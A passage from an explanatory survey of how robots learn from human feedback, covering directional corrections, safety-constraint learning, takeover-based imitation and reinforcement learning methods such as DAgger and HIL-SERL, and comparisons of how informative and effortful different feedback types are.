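
Even the requirement that a correction be an improvement is hard to meet near the goal. Suppose the best steering value is 0.45, the robot steers at 0.40 and the owner pushes it 0.2 to the left. The owner pushed in the correct direction, but the result, 0.60, is further from the best value than before. *Learning from Human Directional Corrections* (Jin, Murphey and colleagues, 2020) avoids this problem by ignoring the size of the push. It assumes only that a small enough movement in the direction of the push would be an improvement. At any distance from the goal, half of all possible directions satisfy this condition.

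Their algorithm keeps track of all the weights that are still possible. To see how a correction removes some of them, suppose the reward for a route is

w₁x + w₂z − ½(x² + z²)

where x is how far left the arm swings, z is how high it lifts the cup, and the last term penalises detours. The best route for any pair of weights is x = w₁ and z = w₂. The robot knows that each weight is between 0 and 1, so the possible pairs form a square. It guesses the centre, (0.5, 0.5), and plans x = 0.5 and z = 0.5.

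The owner pushes the arm left and down by equal amounts. Moving the arm a small distance t in each of those directions changes the reward by approximately

t(w₁ − 0.5) − t(w₂ − 0.5) = t(w₁ − w₂)

This is an improvement only if w₁ is greater than w₂, so the robot discards the half of the square where it isn't. A push twice as hard would double t, but the robot would discard the same half. The robot then finds the largest ellipse that fits in the remaining triangle and takes the ellipse's centre, about (0.67, 0.33), as its next guess. On the next trip it swings further left and carries the cup lower, as the owner wanted.

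The cut always passes through the current guess, because the robot's route is already the best one for that guess and a small push would make almost no difference under those weights. If the robot guesses near the centre of the remaining possibilities, each correction removes at least 1/r of their volume, where r is the number of weights, whichever way the person pushes. For four weights between 0 and 5, at most 55 corrections reduce the possibilities to the volume of a box 0.2 wide on every side. Some weights may still be uncertain, though, because a long, thin region can also have a small volume.

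Seventeen volunteers from an engineering college tested the method in two simulated games, teaching a robot arm to avoid an obstacle and a drone to fly through a gate. Each person played five rounds of each game with this method and five with the update used for physical pushes. They gave all corrections on a keyboard, and for the method that used the size of a correction, holding a key longer meant a larger correction.

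| | Direction only | Direction and size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Successful rounds, arm | 98% | 80% |
| Successful rounds, drone | 94% | 82% |
| Corrections per successful round, arm | 3.7 | 11.2 |
| Corrections per successful round, drone | 3.3 | 12.2 |

All four differences were statistically significant. However, the two methods also differ in how they update the weights, so the study can't show how much of the gain came from ignoring size. Holding down a key is also a less natural way to express size than pushing an arm, where people can feel the resistance.

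People needed far fewer corrections than the theoretical limits because the robot's movements became acceptable long before it had learned the exact weights. Jin and colleagues saw something similar with the method that uses size, which sometimes settled on the wrong weights in a simulation of a swinging pendulum but still produced the right motion. This is consistent with the regret bound, which applies to the quality of results, not the accuracy of the weights. But the wrong weights could still produce a bad route in a new situation.

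### Learning what the robot must never do

The owner may want a firm limit that the robot never crosses, rather than a trade-off between speed and distance from the laptop. *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adapted the cutting method to learn such limits. In model predictive control (MPC), a robot plans a short way ahead, takes the first step and then plans again. The designer supplies the robot's task, and the person's corrections determine the weights of a safety constraint.

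The robot balances its task against a penalty that grows without limit as it approaches the edge of the safe region. Each correction cuts down the set of possible weights in two steps. The first cut keeps the weights under which the push improves this balance. The second keeps those under which the robot's current plan is still safe, because the method assumes that people step in before the robot leaves the safe region. If the owner reacts only once the cup is over the laptop, the second cut will remove the correct weights. For such cases, Xie and colleagues provide an emergency stop, after which the person can restart the robot from a safe position.

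Fifteen people used the method to teach a simulated drone and a simulated robot arm to pass through narrow gaps. They succeeded in 89% of trials with each, using about 16 corrections per success. The same people then corrected a real arm by hand to teach it to pour water into a sink while moving past it. They succeeded in 84% of trials, using about seven corrections per success. The user studies didn't compare the method with any other. In a pendulum simulation, the cutting method needed about 12 corrections, compared with 240 for a method that tried to match the size and direction of each correction.

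Wrong cuts caused most of the failures in the user studies. In one drone trial, the user mistakenly signalled "up" at the start and couldn't recover. A cut permanently removes the weights on one side, whereas a learner that adds to and subtracts from its weights can reverse a mistake after enough good corrections. Xie and colleagues suggest loosening each cut a little to allow for human error.

### When the robot lacks the right feature

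All these methods assume that the robot's features include whatever the person cares about. Suppose the coffee robot has features for height and distance from the owner, but none for the laptop. The owner pushes the arm left, away from the laptop, which also brings the cup closer to the owner. The robot infers that the owner likes the cup close and starts holding it too close at every desk. Simply copying the push would have done less harm. Updating one feature at a time doesn't help, because the robot still has to choose one of the features it has. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person may learn a worse reward than a designer could have written by hand.

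In 2020, Andreea Bobu and colleagues proposed that a robot should estimate how well its known features can explain a correction, and learn less from the correction when they explain it poorly. The robot can do this by estimating β in the choice model. If the corrected route is worth less than the original under every possible setting of the weights, the value of β that best explains the push is 0, which means that the owner pushed at random. A random push is no evidence about the weights, so the robot leaves them unchanged. It still doesn't know what the owner wanted, but it avoids learning something false. A low β could also mean that the owner was clumsy, and the robot can't tell from one push which explanation is right.

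The safety method instead checks whether the robot's guess has reached the edge of its initial box of possible weights. If the true weights lie outside the box, the cuts move the guess to the edge. In a pendulum test, the true weights were 0.6 and 1, but the box only went up to 0.8. The guess moved to the edge, and the algorithm stopped after seven corrections.

This check detects a range that is too narrow, but it can fail to detect a missing feature. Xie and colleagues prove that it works when some weights outside the box would fit every correction. If a feature is missing, there may be no such weights anywhere. Suppose the robot's only feature is distance from the window. At one desk the owner pushes the arm toward the window to avoid a laptop, and at another they push it away from the window for the same reason. One cut removes the low weights and the next removes the high ones. The guess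 settles in the middle of the box and the check detects no problem, even though no weight on that feature can express what the owner wants.

Designers can also use general features that describe the robot's position rather than particular objects. Jin and colleagues used simple polynomials, and their users taught robots to avoid obstacles that the software didn't represent. But preferences learned this way don't carry over well to new situations. In the safety study, the drone's targets were all above the gate, so it kept rising and people mostly corrected it near the top edge. It learned where that edge was but not the bottom one, and Xie and colleagues expect it to fail if the target is below the gate. A coffee robot with only general features could learn to avoid the part of the desk where the laptop sits, but its owner would have to teach it again after moving the laptop.

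## What can an agent learn when a person takes over the controls?

When the coffee robot's owner steers its arm round the laptop, the robot gets a complete action for every moment until the owner lets go. The simplest way to learn from those actions is to copy them. In behavioural cloning, a person does the whole task several times, and the robot trains a policy to predict what the person did in each state.

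The recordings contain only the states that the person reached, and a careful owner never lets the cup get close to the laptop. If the copy drifts too close, it has no example to follow, so it will probably go wrong again and drift further. Suppose it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making its first mistake at each step, and never recovers from it. It will get about 5 steps wrong on average on a trip of 100 steps, but about 19 on a trip of 200, because the longer trip has more chances to make that mistake and more steps left afterwards. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the general limit: if the copy errs with probability ε in the states the person visits, and each bad step has a cost of at most 1, the copy's total cost over T steps can exceed the person's by up to T²ε.

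### Practising under supervision

Their solution, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects the expert's advice in the states that the learner reaches:

1. Record the expert doing the task and train a policy to copy them.
2. Let the policy control the robot, and record the states it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy on the whole set and return to step 2.

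After enough rounds, the designer keeps the policy that does best in a separate test. The expert can control some of the steps in early rounds, since a poor policy reaches states that a better one never would.

The robot now has examples of how to get the cup away from the laptop. If a policy errs with probability ε in the states it reaches itself, its extra penalty over a task of T steps is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total if the expert acts from then on. If the expert can always undo a mistake with a penalty of 2, and ε is 0.001, the limit is 0.2 for 100 steps and only doubles, to 0.4, for 200.

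This guarantee depends on mistakes being recoverable. If one wrong move spills the coffee and ruins the rest of the trip, u can be as large as T, and DAgger's guarantee is no better than that of plain copying. The learner must also be able to represent a policy that matches the expert well across all the collected states, and the number of rounds must grow roughly in proportion to uT.

Later theory narrowed the gap between the two methods. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that plain copying can also achieve linear growth if training penalises the policy by −log of the probability it gave to the expert's action, rather than counting mismatches. Their result assumes that the expert always does the same thing in the same state, and that the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly and uses one policy for every step. Under these assumptions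 alone, DAgger and similar methods can't do better. Human teachers do vary, and the quadratic growth can then return unless mistakes are recoverable. Foster and colleagues also think that practising under supervision probably has real benefits that existing theory is too coarse to explain.

### Letting the person decide when to step in

With DAgger, a person may have to name the right steering angle for a car they aren't driving. This is awkward because people steer by reacting to how the car responds, and here it doesn't respond to them. In versions that let the expert drive part of the time, control switches at random from one step to the next, which can feel like a delay in the steering and lead people to overcorrect.

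In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger; Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), the learner drives a car until the person decides that it is in danger. The person then takes full control, brings the car back to safety and returns control to the learner. The algorithm adds only the person's actions during these recoveries to its training data.

Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a two-lane road with parked cars to weave between, both in simulation and in a real car with simulated obstacles. Each method started from a policy trained on 10,000 human actions, then received up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned to avoid collisions and stay on the road faster and more steadily than DAgger or plain copying. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the learner was in control more of the time. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the drivers' actions got worse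 because the steering seemed delayed.

HG-DAgger also measures how much several copies of the policy disagree whenever the person takes over. It averages this disagreement over the last quarter of takeovers and uses the result as a threshold for judging where the finished policy is likely to be unsafe. The method doesn't suit tasks where things go wrong too quickly for a person to spot the danger and react.

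### Four ways to read a takeover

HG-DAgger doesn't use the robot action that alarmed the person or the steps that led up to it, but other algorithms do. Suppose the coffee robot is steering at 0.10, towards the laptop, when the owner takes over and steers at 0.45.

| What the takeover means | Training rule | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An action to copy | Make 0.45 more likely in this state | HG-DAgger |
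| A preference for the owner's action | Give 0.45 a high value and 0.10 a low one | Proxy Value Propagation |
| A sign that the robot was going wrong | Give a negative reward when the takeover begins | RLIF |
| Experience | Learn from the task reward that follows 0.45 | HIL-SERL |

Proxy Value Propagation (PVP) needs no task reward. According to Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), it labels the person's actions with high values and the overridden actions with low ones, then spreads these values to other steps by the usual rule for learning from future value. If the labels are 1 and −1 and γ is 0.9, the value of a step that leads straight to the state where the owner steered at 0.45 moves towards 0.9, and the value of the step before it moves towards 0.81. This lets the robot learn about moves that nobody labelled. But it also gives a high value to the step that brought the arm into trouble, because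 a good action was available in the state that step led to.

*RLIF: Interactive Imitation Learning as Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats that step in the opposite way, giving the robot a negative reward, say −1, when a takeover begins and 0 the rest of the time. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the step before the takeover is worth −0.9 and the one before that −0.81, so the robot learns to avoid situations in which the owner interferes. The owner doesn't have to steer well, as long as they step in at the right moments. However, a robot that nobody is watching gets the maximum reward of 0 no matter what it does.

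HIL-SERL, the system in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), needs a task reward, usually 1 for success and 0 otherwise. It stores a few initial demonstrations in one memory and all later experience in another. Steps the person controls go into both. Each training batch takes half its examples from each memory, so the robot revisits the person's steps more often than its own. The system doesn't assume those steps were right, so if the owner steers at 0.45 and knocks over a lamp, the robot can learn from the failed trip that 0.45 was a poor choice.

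*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) used HIL-SERL as a baseline on a real robot arm. After training, HIL-SERL succeeded in 75% of attempts at folding a towel, 90% at inserting a USB plug and 84% on average over five tasks. A person controlled the arm for 54% of the training steps. The training budget matched that of the paper's own method, whose runs took between 29 and 131 minutes. HIL-SERL can fail completely on longer tasks. In *BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026), it never succeeded at hanging up a bag of snacks after 90 episodes of robot data, or at placing a bowl on a plate after 45, even though the operator was in control more than 90% of the time.

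### One takeover, several future states

A careful person takes over early, before the cup gets near the laptop. This keeps the laptop dry, but the robot gets no example of what to do at the laptop's edge, where it may well end up when working alone. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, address this by teaching the robot about states it has only predicted.

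Before the robot acts, a program predicts its path for the next ten steps, assuming that it keeps repeating its current action, and draws the path on the person's screen. If the person takes over, the algorithm assumes that they would also prefer their action to the robot's in each of the first L predicted states. For each of these states s, with a⁺ for the person's action and a⁻ for the robot's, training reduces

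−log sigmoid( β log π(s, a⁺) − β log π(s, a⁻) )

This resembles the DPO formula but needs no starting model. The algorithm also copies the person's actions in the states where they actually took over.

If L is too short, the robot learns too little about the dangerous states ahead, and if it's too long, some of the labels are wrong. Steering hard left may be right both now and two steps from now, but after eight steps the cup could be past the laptop, where the same action would take it off the desk. Cai and colleagues prove a limit on how far the robot falls short of the person. One term, for the mismatch between the labelled states and those the robot visits, shrinks as L increases, while another, for wrong labels, grows. In a driving simulator, success rose as L went from 2 to 4, then levelled off and eventually fell.

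After a real person supervised 10,000 steps in the simulator, the policy completed 76% of its test drives, compared with 46% for PVP. The person drove for 2,900 of those steps, against 4,900 with PVP, and the session took 12 minutes. A policy trained only to copy 20,000 steps of human driving never completed a test drive. In tests with a simulated expert, the full method succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 42% for copying alone and 4% for the predicted preferences alone, so the robot needs both. The researchers haven't tried the method on a physical robot.

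### When do people step in?

Predictive Preference Learning assumes that the person knows the best action and performs it accurately. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) checked what people actually do. Eight people experienced in controlling robots supervised a simulated arm on three tasks while it trained with HIL-SERL, for about 200,000 steps in total. The researchers trained a separate reference policy for each task and used its value function, V*, to measure how close the arm was to finishing the task.

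In this study, people tended to step in after V* had levelled off or fallen. The arm's recent progress, V* now minus V* a few steps earlier, differed between the times people took over and the times they didn't, but its latest action was about equally good in both cases. Earlier simulations of human teachers often assumed that people react to a single bad action.

Teegavarapu and colleagues built a simulated person who is more likely to take over when progress drops below a threshold. On held-out data, this model identified 61% of interventions, compared with 45% for a model that judges only the latest action. However, only 17.5% of the interventions it predicted were real. It may still be good enough for comparing algorithms, because it produced the same ranking of six algorithms as tests in which four people trained robots. The other simulated people did not produce that ranking.

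The participants' task was to step in when the arm seemed to be failing or making too little progress. If the researchers told them this in advance, the instructions may explain part of the pattern.

The corrections were often poor. According to the reference policy, the arm needed on average 3.16 times as many steps to finish after a person's corrective action as after the best one, compared with 1.91 times for ordinary demonstrations. About 30% of takeovers moved the arm further from its goal. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant, so an algorithm that always prefers the person's action would often be wrong. These figures may understate the quality of the corrections, because a reference policy that grasps an object from the left may undervalue a good grasp from the right.

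### Learning from imperfect takeovers

Teegavarapu and colleagues treat a takeover as a hint about where to explore. Their algorithm, Q-OIL, adds a bonus to the task reward for each step that the person controls. In a standard learner, this would encourage mistakes, much as treating praise as reward encourages the coffee robot to circle. If delivering the coffee earns 1 and the bonus is 0.1, a mistake that makes the person take over for 20 steps can earn 2 in bonuses, more than the delivery.

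Q-OIL avoids this by keeping two estimates of value. Q_task learns only from the task reward. Q_opt, which trains the policy, adds the bonus for the current step but takes the value of everything afterwards from Q_task:

target for Q_opt(s, a) = r + bonus + γ Q_task(s′, a′)

The bonus therefore makes the agent favor the owner's steering without rewarding the mistake before it, and it matters less as takeovers become rarer. The researchers tested Q-OIL on a two-armed robot that already had a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. After training, the robot put a bottle in a backpack's side pocket in 15 of 30 attempts, while the same system without the bonus never succeeded. The operator also controlled 18% of the training steps with the bonus, compared with 25% without it.

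OHP-RL, from Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), treats the takeover as a preference but lets the preference weaken as the robot improves. In states where the person took over, it learns a weight with the target

sigmoid( Q(s, person's action) − Q(s, policy's current action) )

It then takes the distance from the policy's current action to the person's action, subtracts the distance to the action the person rejected, and multiplies the difference by this weight. It trains the policy to minimise the result. If the owner replaced 0.10 with 0.45, this pulls the policy from 0.10 up to 0.45, but any action further left gives the same result as 0.45. The preference therefore works partly like a directional correction, and ordinary reinforcement learning can determine the exact value. In states where nobody took over, training pushes the weight towards zero.

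Mo and colleagues compared several methods on a real robot arm, which then worked without human help. One method, SiLRI, combines reinforcement learning with copying the person's actions.

| Method | Press a bell | Push a ball | Move a sandbag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HG-DAgger | 64% | 26% | 12% |
| PVP, modified for these tasks | 100% | 32% | 34% |
| HIL-SERL | 98% | 36% | 16% |
| SiLRI | 100% | 46% | 66% |
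| OHP-RL | 100% | 70% | 68% |

OHP-RL had a clear lead only with the ball. With the sandbag, it did about as well as SiLRI until the researchers changed the takeovers so that the person moved the arm somewhere safe instead of back towards the task. SiLRI's success rate then fell to 30% and OHP-RL's to 52%, which suggests that learning preferences from rough corrections works better than copying them. Comparing the two actions' values mattered less than the design implies. On the bell task, a version that trained the weight towards a constant 0.5 in takeover states also succeeded every time, though it took about 3.0 seconds instead of 2.4.

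### Trusting the consistent part of a correction

A person can be precise about one part of a movement and careless about another. The coffee robot's owner might always push the arm about 0.3 to the left but raise it by a different amount each time. BEE, Zhao and colleagues' method, gives weight to the consistent leftward push and lets the robot find the best height itself.

BEE starts with π0.5, a vision-language-action model from the company Physical Intelligence, which the researchers first fine-tune on each task and then freeze. A small additional policy learns to adjust the actions that this model proposes. BEE stores each human correction with the proposal it replaced, and trains another network to predict the average correction and its variance in every dimension. Reinforcement learning then improves the small policy, while a penalty discourages it from breaking this limit:

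average over dimensions of (policy's action − predicted corrected action)² / variance ≤ a fixed threshold

If the owner's leftward pushes have a standard deviation of 0.05, a policy that steers 0.1 away from the predicted correction contributes (0.1/0.05)² = 4 to the average. If the changes in height have a standard deviation of 0.3, a 0.1 difference in height contributes only (0.1/0.3)² ≈ 0.11.

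On a task where a robot plugs in a phone charger, the corrections varied about three times as much in the least consistent joint as in the most consistent one. BEE averaged 91.2% success on three real tasks and one simulated one, up from 38.8% for the fine-tuned model alone. RL Token, which also learns from takeovers, averaged 57.5% with the same amount of robot data. RL Token replaces the model's stored proposal with the person's correction, so it trains with human actions as proposals, which it won't receive when it works alone. The operator controlled 30.5% of the training steps for BEE and 49.0% for RL Token.

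Copying the operator can make a capable robot worse. The fine-tuned model already succeeded at the final stage of the charging task 90% of the time. Further training with DAgger reduced this to 63%, while BEE reached 100%. But variance measures only how consistent the operator is, so an operator who makes the same mistake every time will constrain the robot most tightly around that mistake. Zhao and colleagues also warn that the predicted variances are less reliable where there are few corrections.

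### Software that takes over

In Lin and colleagues' system, UniIntervene++, software handles most of the interventions. A scheduler chooses which of three controllers runs the arm for the next stretch of the task. The first is the policy the robot is learning. The second steers the arm back to a point on a recorded successful path, and the third follows a structured plan for the task, using the objects' estimated positions. The scheduler learns the value of each choice from the task reward, minus a penalty for using help and for taking a long time. Its training data goes to a HIL-SERL learner, which treats the software's interventions as it would a person's.

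A scheduler like this might rely on the helpers so much that it never tests what the learning policy can do. The system therefore sets aside periods in which the policy works alone, and lengthens them when the policy does well. On a ring-moving task, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% during training, while its success rate when tested alone rose from zero to 88%.

Over five tasks, the final policies succeeded 89.7% of the time, six percentage points more than HIL-SERL's. People controlled 0.77% of the training steps, compared with 54% for HIL-SERL. But the software and the operator together controlled 56% of the steps, so the robot still needed a lot of help. The researchers also tried two tasks without the structured plan, and the robot never succeeded at either. The 0.77% figure doesn't include the work of preparing such a plan for each new task.

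## Which kind of feedback costs people the least effort?

With UniIntervene++, people controlled less than 1% of the training steps, but someone had to prepare a structured plan for each new task. Whether that counts as little effort depends on the measure. Researchers often call a method "sample-efficient", but the samples may be steps the agent takes, signals the person gives or minutes of the person's attention. None of these measures includes the skill the feedback requires.

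Suppose the coffee robot's owner can teach it in two ways. With comparisons, the robot practises alone and the owner later judges pairs of clips, at ten seconds a pair. With takeovers, the owner watches every trip and steers when the cup gets too close to the laptop. The figures here are invented:

| | Comparisons | Takeovers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robot moves, at one per second | 10,000 | 2,000 |
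| Signals from the owner | 60 | 20 |
| Owner's time | 10 minutes | 33 minutes |
| Skill needed | Recognising the better trip | Steering the arm |

Takeovers need fewer moves and signals, but comparisons take less time and skill from the owner. The measures of effort also gave different results in Krening and Feigh's user study, where the two agents received similar amounts of input but differed in training time.

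### How much information fits in one signal?

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. Saying "right" or "wrong" and choosing between two clips each give at most 1 bit. Naming one of k actions gives at most log₂(k) bits, which is about 1.6 bits for the coffee robot's three moves and 3 bits for a robot with eight moves. Saying "more" or "less" in each of n dimensions gives at most n bits, so correcting every joint of a seven-jointed arm could give up to 7 bits.

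In practice, feedback usually carries less information than the maximum possible, partly because the robot can often predict it. Suppose one of eight moves is right and the robot tries one at random. The label will be "wrong" seven times out of eight, and a "wrong" label rules out only the move the robot tried. This first label therefore carries 0.54 bits on average. If the robot never repeats a move, it needs 4.4 labels on average to find the right one, while a teacher could name the right move in one signal.

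Mistakes reduce the information further. If a label is correct with probability C, and both labels are equally error-prone, it carries at most

1 + C log₂(C) + (1 − C) log₂(1 − C) bits

A label conveys 0.28 bits of information when C is 0.8 and 0.007 bits when C is 0.55, so a teacher who is barely better than chance would need to give nearly forty times as many labels to convey the same amount.

A comparison can also be wasted. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) has the robot choose the pair of clips whose answer should most reduce its uncertainty about the reward weights. If the owner considers only the distance from the laptop, and that distance is the same in both clips, the robot learns nothing from the answer.

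### Naming an action or judging one

Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2022), in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well people give the two simplest kinds of feedback. They recruited 20 students with no experience of machine learning and explained how to get an underpowered car up a hill. Ten of them judged the car's last action, and the other ten told it to accelerate left or right next. At each step they had about half a second to press a key, and they could stop whenever they thought the car had learned or they got tired of helping. A companion paper, *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), gives the averages:

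| | Judging the last action | Naming the next action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct feedback | 48% | 95% |
| Steps with feedback | 27% | 47% |

Both groups had two keys, so each press could carry at most 1 bit. By the formula above, the action advice carried up to 0.7 bits per press and the judgements carried almost none.

Bignold and colleagues suspect that delay explains the gap. If "left" arrives one step late, it is probably still good advice, because neighbouring states usually have the same best action. A late "wrong" is applied to the next action instead, which an untrained agent chooses almost at random. TAMER divides each mark among recent moves to handle this delay, but this agent added each mark to its latest reward. The 48% may therefore reflect the timing of the key presses more than people's ability to judge.

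People who named actions gave feedback on more than twice as many steps before the session ended (p = 0.037), although most people in both groups said they were happy with the time they had spent. The difference in the share of steps with feedback is less certain (p = 0.11). It is significant only by the researchers' unusually loose threshold of 0.1146, which equals the p-value of another of their tests.

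### Demonstrating or comparing

In simulated grid worlds, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) found that a demonstration is far more informative than a comparison only when the teacher is fairly reliable (*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*). A demonstration can convey more because the teacher chooses from every possible route rather than two. But when the teacher was erratic, the best comparison carried more information than the best demonstration, even if the teacher was equally reliable at both.

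A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the owner's favourite of 100 possible routes is worth 1 and the others are worth 0. The robot knows that the favourite is one of eight routes. It can ask the owner for a demonstration or for a comparison of two of the eight. As in the choice model for corrections, β measures how reliably the owner picks the better option.

| | Demonstration | Comparison |
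| --- | --- | --- |
| β = 10 (very reliable) | 2.98 bits | 0.25 bits |
| β = 1 (erratic) | 0.012 bits | 0.040 bits |

An erratic owner usually demonstrates one of the 92 routes that give no information about the favourite. When the robot asks the owner to compare routes instead, it can leave those 92 out.

Ghosal and colleagues also tested seven people in a grid world where slippery controls made demonstrating hard. The participants answered comparisons almost perfectly. A robot that chose which kind of feedback to request learned much better when it first estimated how reliable each person was at each kind. The robot didn't account for how long each kind took or how tiring it was, and the researchers list adding these factors as future work.

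The largest comparison of feedback types has the same limitation. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulated six kinds of feedback in ten environments: six walking or swimming robots, one robot arm and three driving tasks. The feedback kinds were ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrected versions of the agent's behaviour, and two types of description, one scoring a group of similar situations and actions and the other comparing two such groups. They trained a reward model on each kind of feedback, then trained an agent on that model's rewards.

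Descriptions generally produced the best agents, except in the swimming task, where demonstrations did. Other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons across the environments. When the researchers added errors, the reward models trained on descriptions stayed closest to the true reward, while those trained on ratings and comparisons got much worse. In the swimming task and with a four-legged robot, agents trained on any of the six kinds of feedback did much worse than agents trained on the true reward.

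Each reward model learned from 10,000 pieces of feedback, regardless of type. At ten seconds each, that would take a person about 28 hours, and a demonstration would normally take longer than a comparison. The descriptions also came from a program that knew the true reward and could average it over thousands of situations. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that such descriptions would be hard to collect from people. Their results rank the types of feedback by how useful they are, without accounting for the effort of providing them.

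### Minutes and tiredness

Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, measured the effort of giving feedback among ten adults with partial or complete paralysis. Participants watched videos of a robot helping to prepare a meal and expressed their preferences about its speed, its distance from them and how often it should notify them. Each person used three methods in random order.

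| Method | Average time | Finished? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questionnaire | 4 min 10 s | Yes |
| Spoken or written comments | 6 min 16 s | Yes |
| Comparing pairs | 30 min (the time limit) | No, about 41 of 153 pairs |

At that pace, all 153 comparisons would have taken nearly two hours. Participants also rated each method on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard measure of how demanding a task feels. Comments scored better than comparisons on all six of its scales. They also scored better than the questionnaire on mental and physical demand, despite taking two minutes longer. They scored slightly worse than the questionnaire on effort and frustration, but only because of one participant who had just done the comparisons.

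Comparing every pair takes more effort than any other way of using comparisons. Shankar and colleagues think that even a robot that picked the most informative pairs would demand too much effort from these users, but they didn't test such a robot. Comments need a system that can interpret them. In their study, language models turned comments of 4 to 226 words into rules for the robot.

A robot that chooses its comparisons well may need only a few. In Merker and colleagues' method, the robot works out which features it learned poorly from demonstrations, discards what it learned about them and chooses comparisons that focus on them. In simulation, after five comparisons, this method earned 13% more reward on average than the standard way of choosing pairs. In a study with 12 people and ten comparisons per task, it significantly improved the learned reward without adding to their workload.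 Telling people which feature to focus on improved the reward further and made the work feel easier. However, the robot in that study knew exactly which feature was missing, whereas in practice it would sometimes guess wrong.

Continuing the explanations for too long can also make results worse. In simulations with one badly taught feature, results improved at first and then declined, because people who looked only at that feature gave no information about how to weigh it against the others.

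Merker and colleagues compared these ratings with those of 12 other people who had taught a robot by moving its arm. Physical demand was 3.8 out of 100 for comparisons and 31.7 for moving the arm. Overall workload was 17.4 for comparisons and 24.2 for moving the arm, a difference too small to be statistically significant in groups of this size. With physical demand excluded, the workload scores were 20.1 and 22.7. Comparisons took less physical effort, but there is no clear evidence that they required less thought.

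In writing tasks, people also judge an answer faster than they produce one. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), workers took about six minutes per question, whether they marked specific errors in one answer or compared answers. Writing a full answer took about 15 minutes in an earlier project. Workers agreed with each other more often when marking errors than when comparing answers. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) also reports that people criticised a summary faster than they wrote an ideal one. The criticisms averaged 20 tokens (words or parts of words), half the length of the ideal summaries.

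More detailed feedback can take little extra time. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), feedback on individual passages took 9% more annotation time and raised a model's Elo rating from 1612 to 1634. With a 22-point gap, the higher-rated model should win about 53% of comparisons between the two.

### Is "too hot" better than "not quite right"?

Nie, Kolobov and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Directional Feedback for LLM-based Optimizers*, distinguish "this coffee is too hot", which gives a direction, from "the temperature is not quite right", which does not. Suppose coffee has five attributes, such as temperature and sweetness, and exactly one is either too high or too low, with all ten possible faults equally likely. A low score would show only that something was wrong. "The temperature is not quite right" narrows the ten faults to two, which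 provides 2.3 bits of information, while "too hot" identifies the exact fault and provides 3.3 bits.

In experiments from 2023, researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to find the lowest point of each of four mathematical functions by choosing two numbers, with ten attempts per function. The models saw the result of every attempt, and in some conditions they also received feedback. Directional feedback gave the function's slope at the point the model had just tried, and non-directional feedback named the number that needed to change.

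GPT-3.5 often failed when given only results, while GPT-4 could use its earlier attempts to improve. Both did better with directional feedback, in this case the true slope, and their final answers were then about as good as those of a standard optimisation algorithm. Suggestions that another call to the same model wrote from past results also helped, but less than the true slope.

The directional feedback gave more information than "too hot", because a slope also shows how steeply the result is changing. It also came from a program and was always correct. Both models are now several generations old. GPT-4's success with results alone suggests that a stronger model may need directional feedback less, at least when it can measure its own results.

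### When can a comment save a million attempts?

Three of the four researchers later helped develop a theory of how much effort detailed feedback can save. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that never sees its reward and has to infer it from feedback. In one example, the learner must find a chain of L reasoning steps, with S options for each step, by proposing a whole chain at a time.

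| Feedback on each attempt | Difficulty grows with | Example: 10 steps, 4 options each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether every step is right | Sᴸ | 1,048,576 |
| Where the first mistake is | S × L | 40 |
| How to correct the first mistake | L | 10 |
| The whole correct answer | Neither | 1 |

The numbers in the last column ignore constant factors. If the feedback is only that an attempt failed, the learner can rule out just one of the million chains. If the feedback identifies the first mistake, everything before that point must be right, so the learner can work on one step at a time. A correction also saves it from trying the other options for that step.

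The exponential saving comes from judging each step instead of the whole answer, which doesn't require language. A teacher who presses "right" or "wrong" after every step also reveals where the first mistake is. Words are more useful in the third row, where the teacher has to supply a replacement for which there may be no button.

To extend the analysis to other problems, Xu and colleagues define a measure called the transfer eluder dimension. It is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which each action's reward is still uncertain, because two explanations fit the earlier feedback but predict different rewards for that action. If feedback can distinguish any two explanations that predict different rewards, this measure is never larger than the equivalent measure for learning from the reward itself.

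The theory assumes that the true explanation is among those the learner considers, that the learner can tell when a comment contradicts an explanation, and that comments don't consistently favour a false one. An owner who always says "too fast" when the real problem is the route would mislead the learner. The measure can also exaggerate the difficulty. It may be infinite even when a comment names the best action, which lets the learner finish in one step. *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (2026) presents a method that searches for answers satisfying all of a user's hidden requirements instead of estimating a reward.

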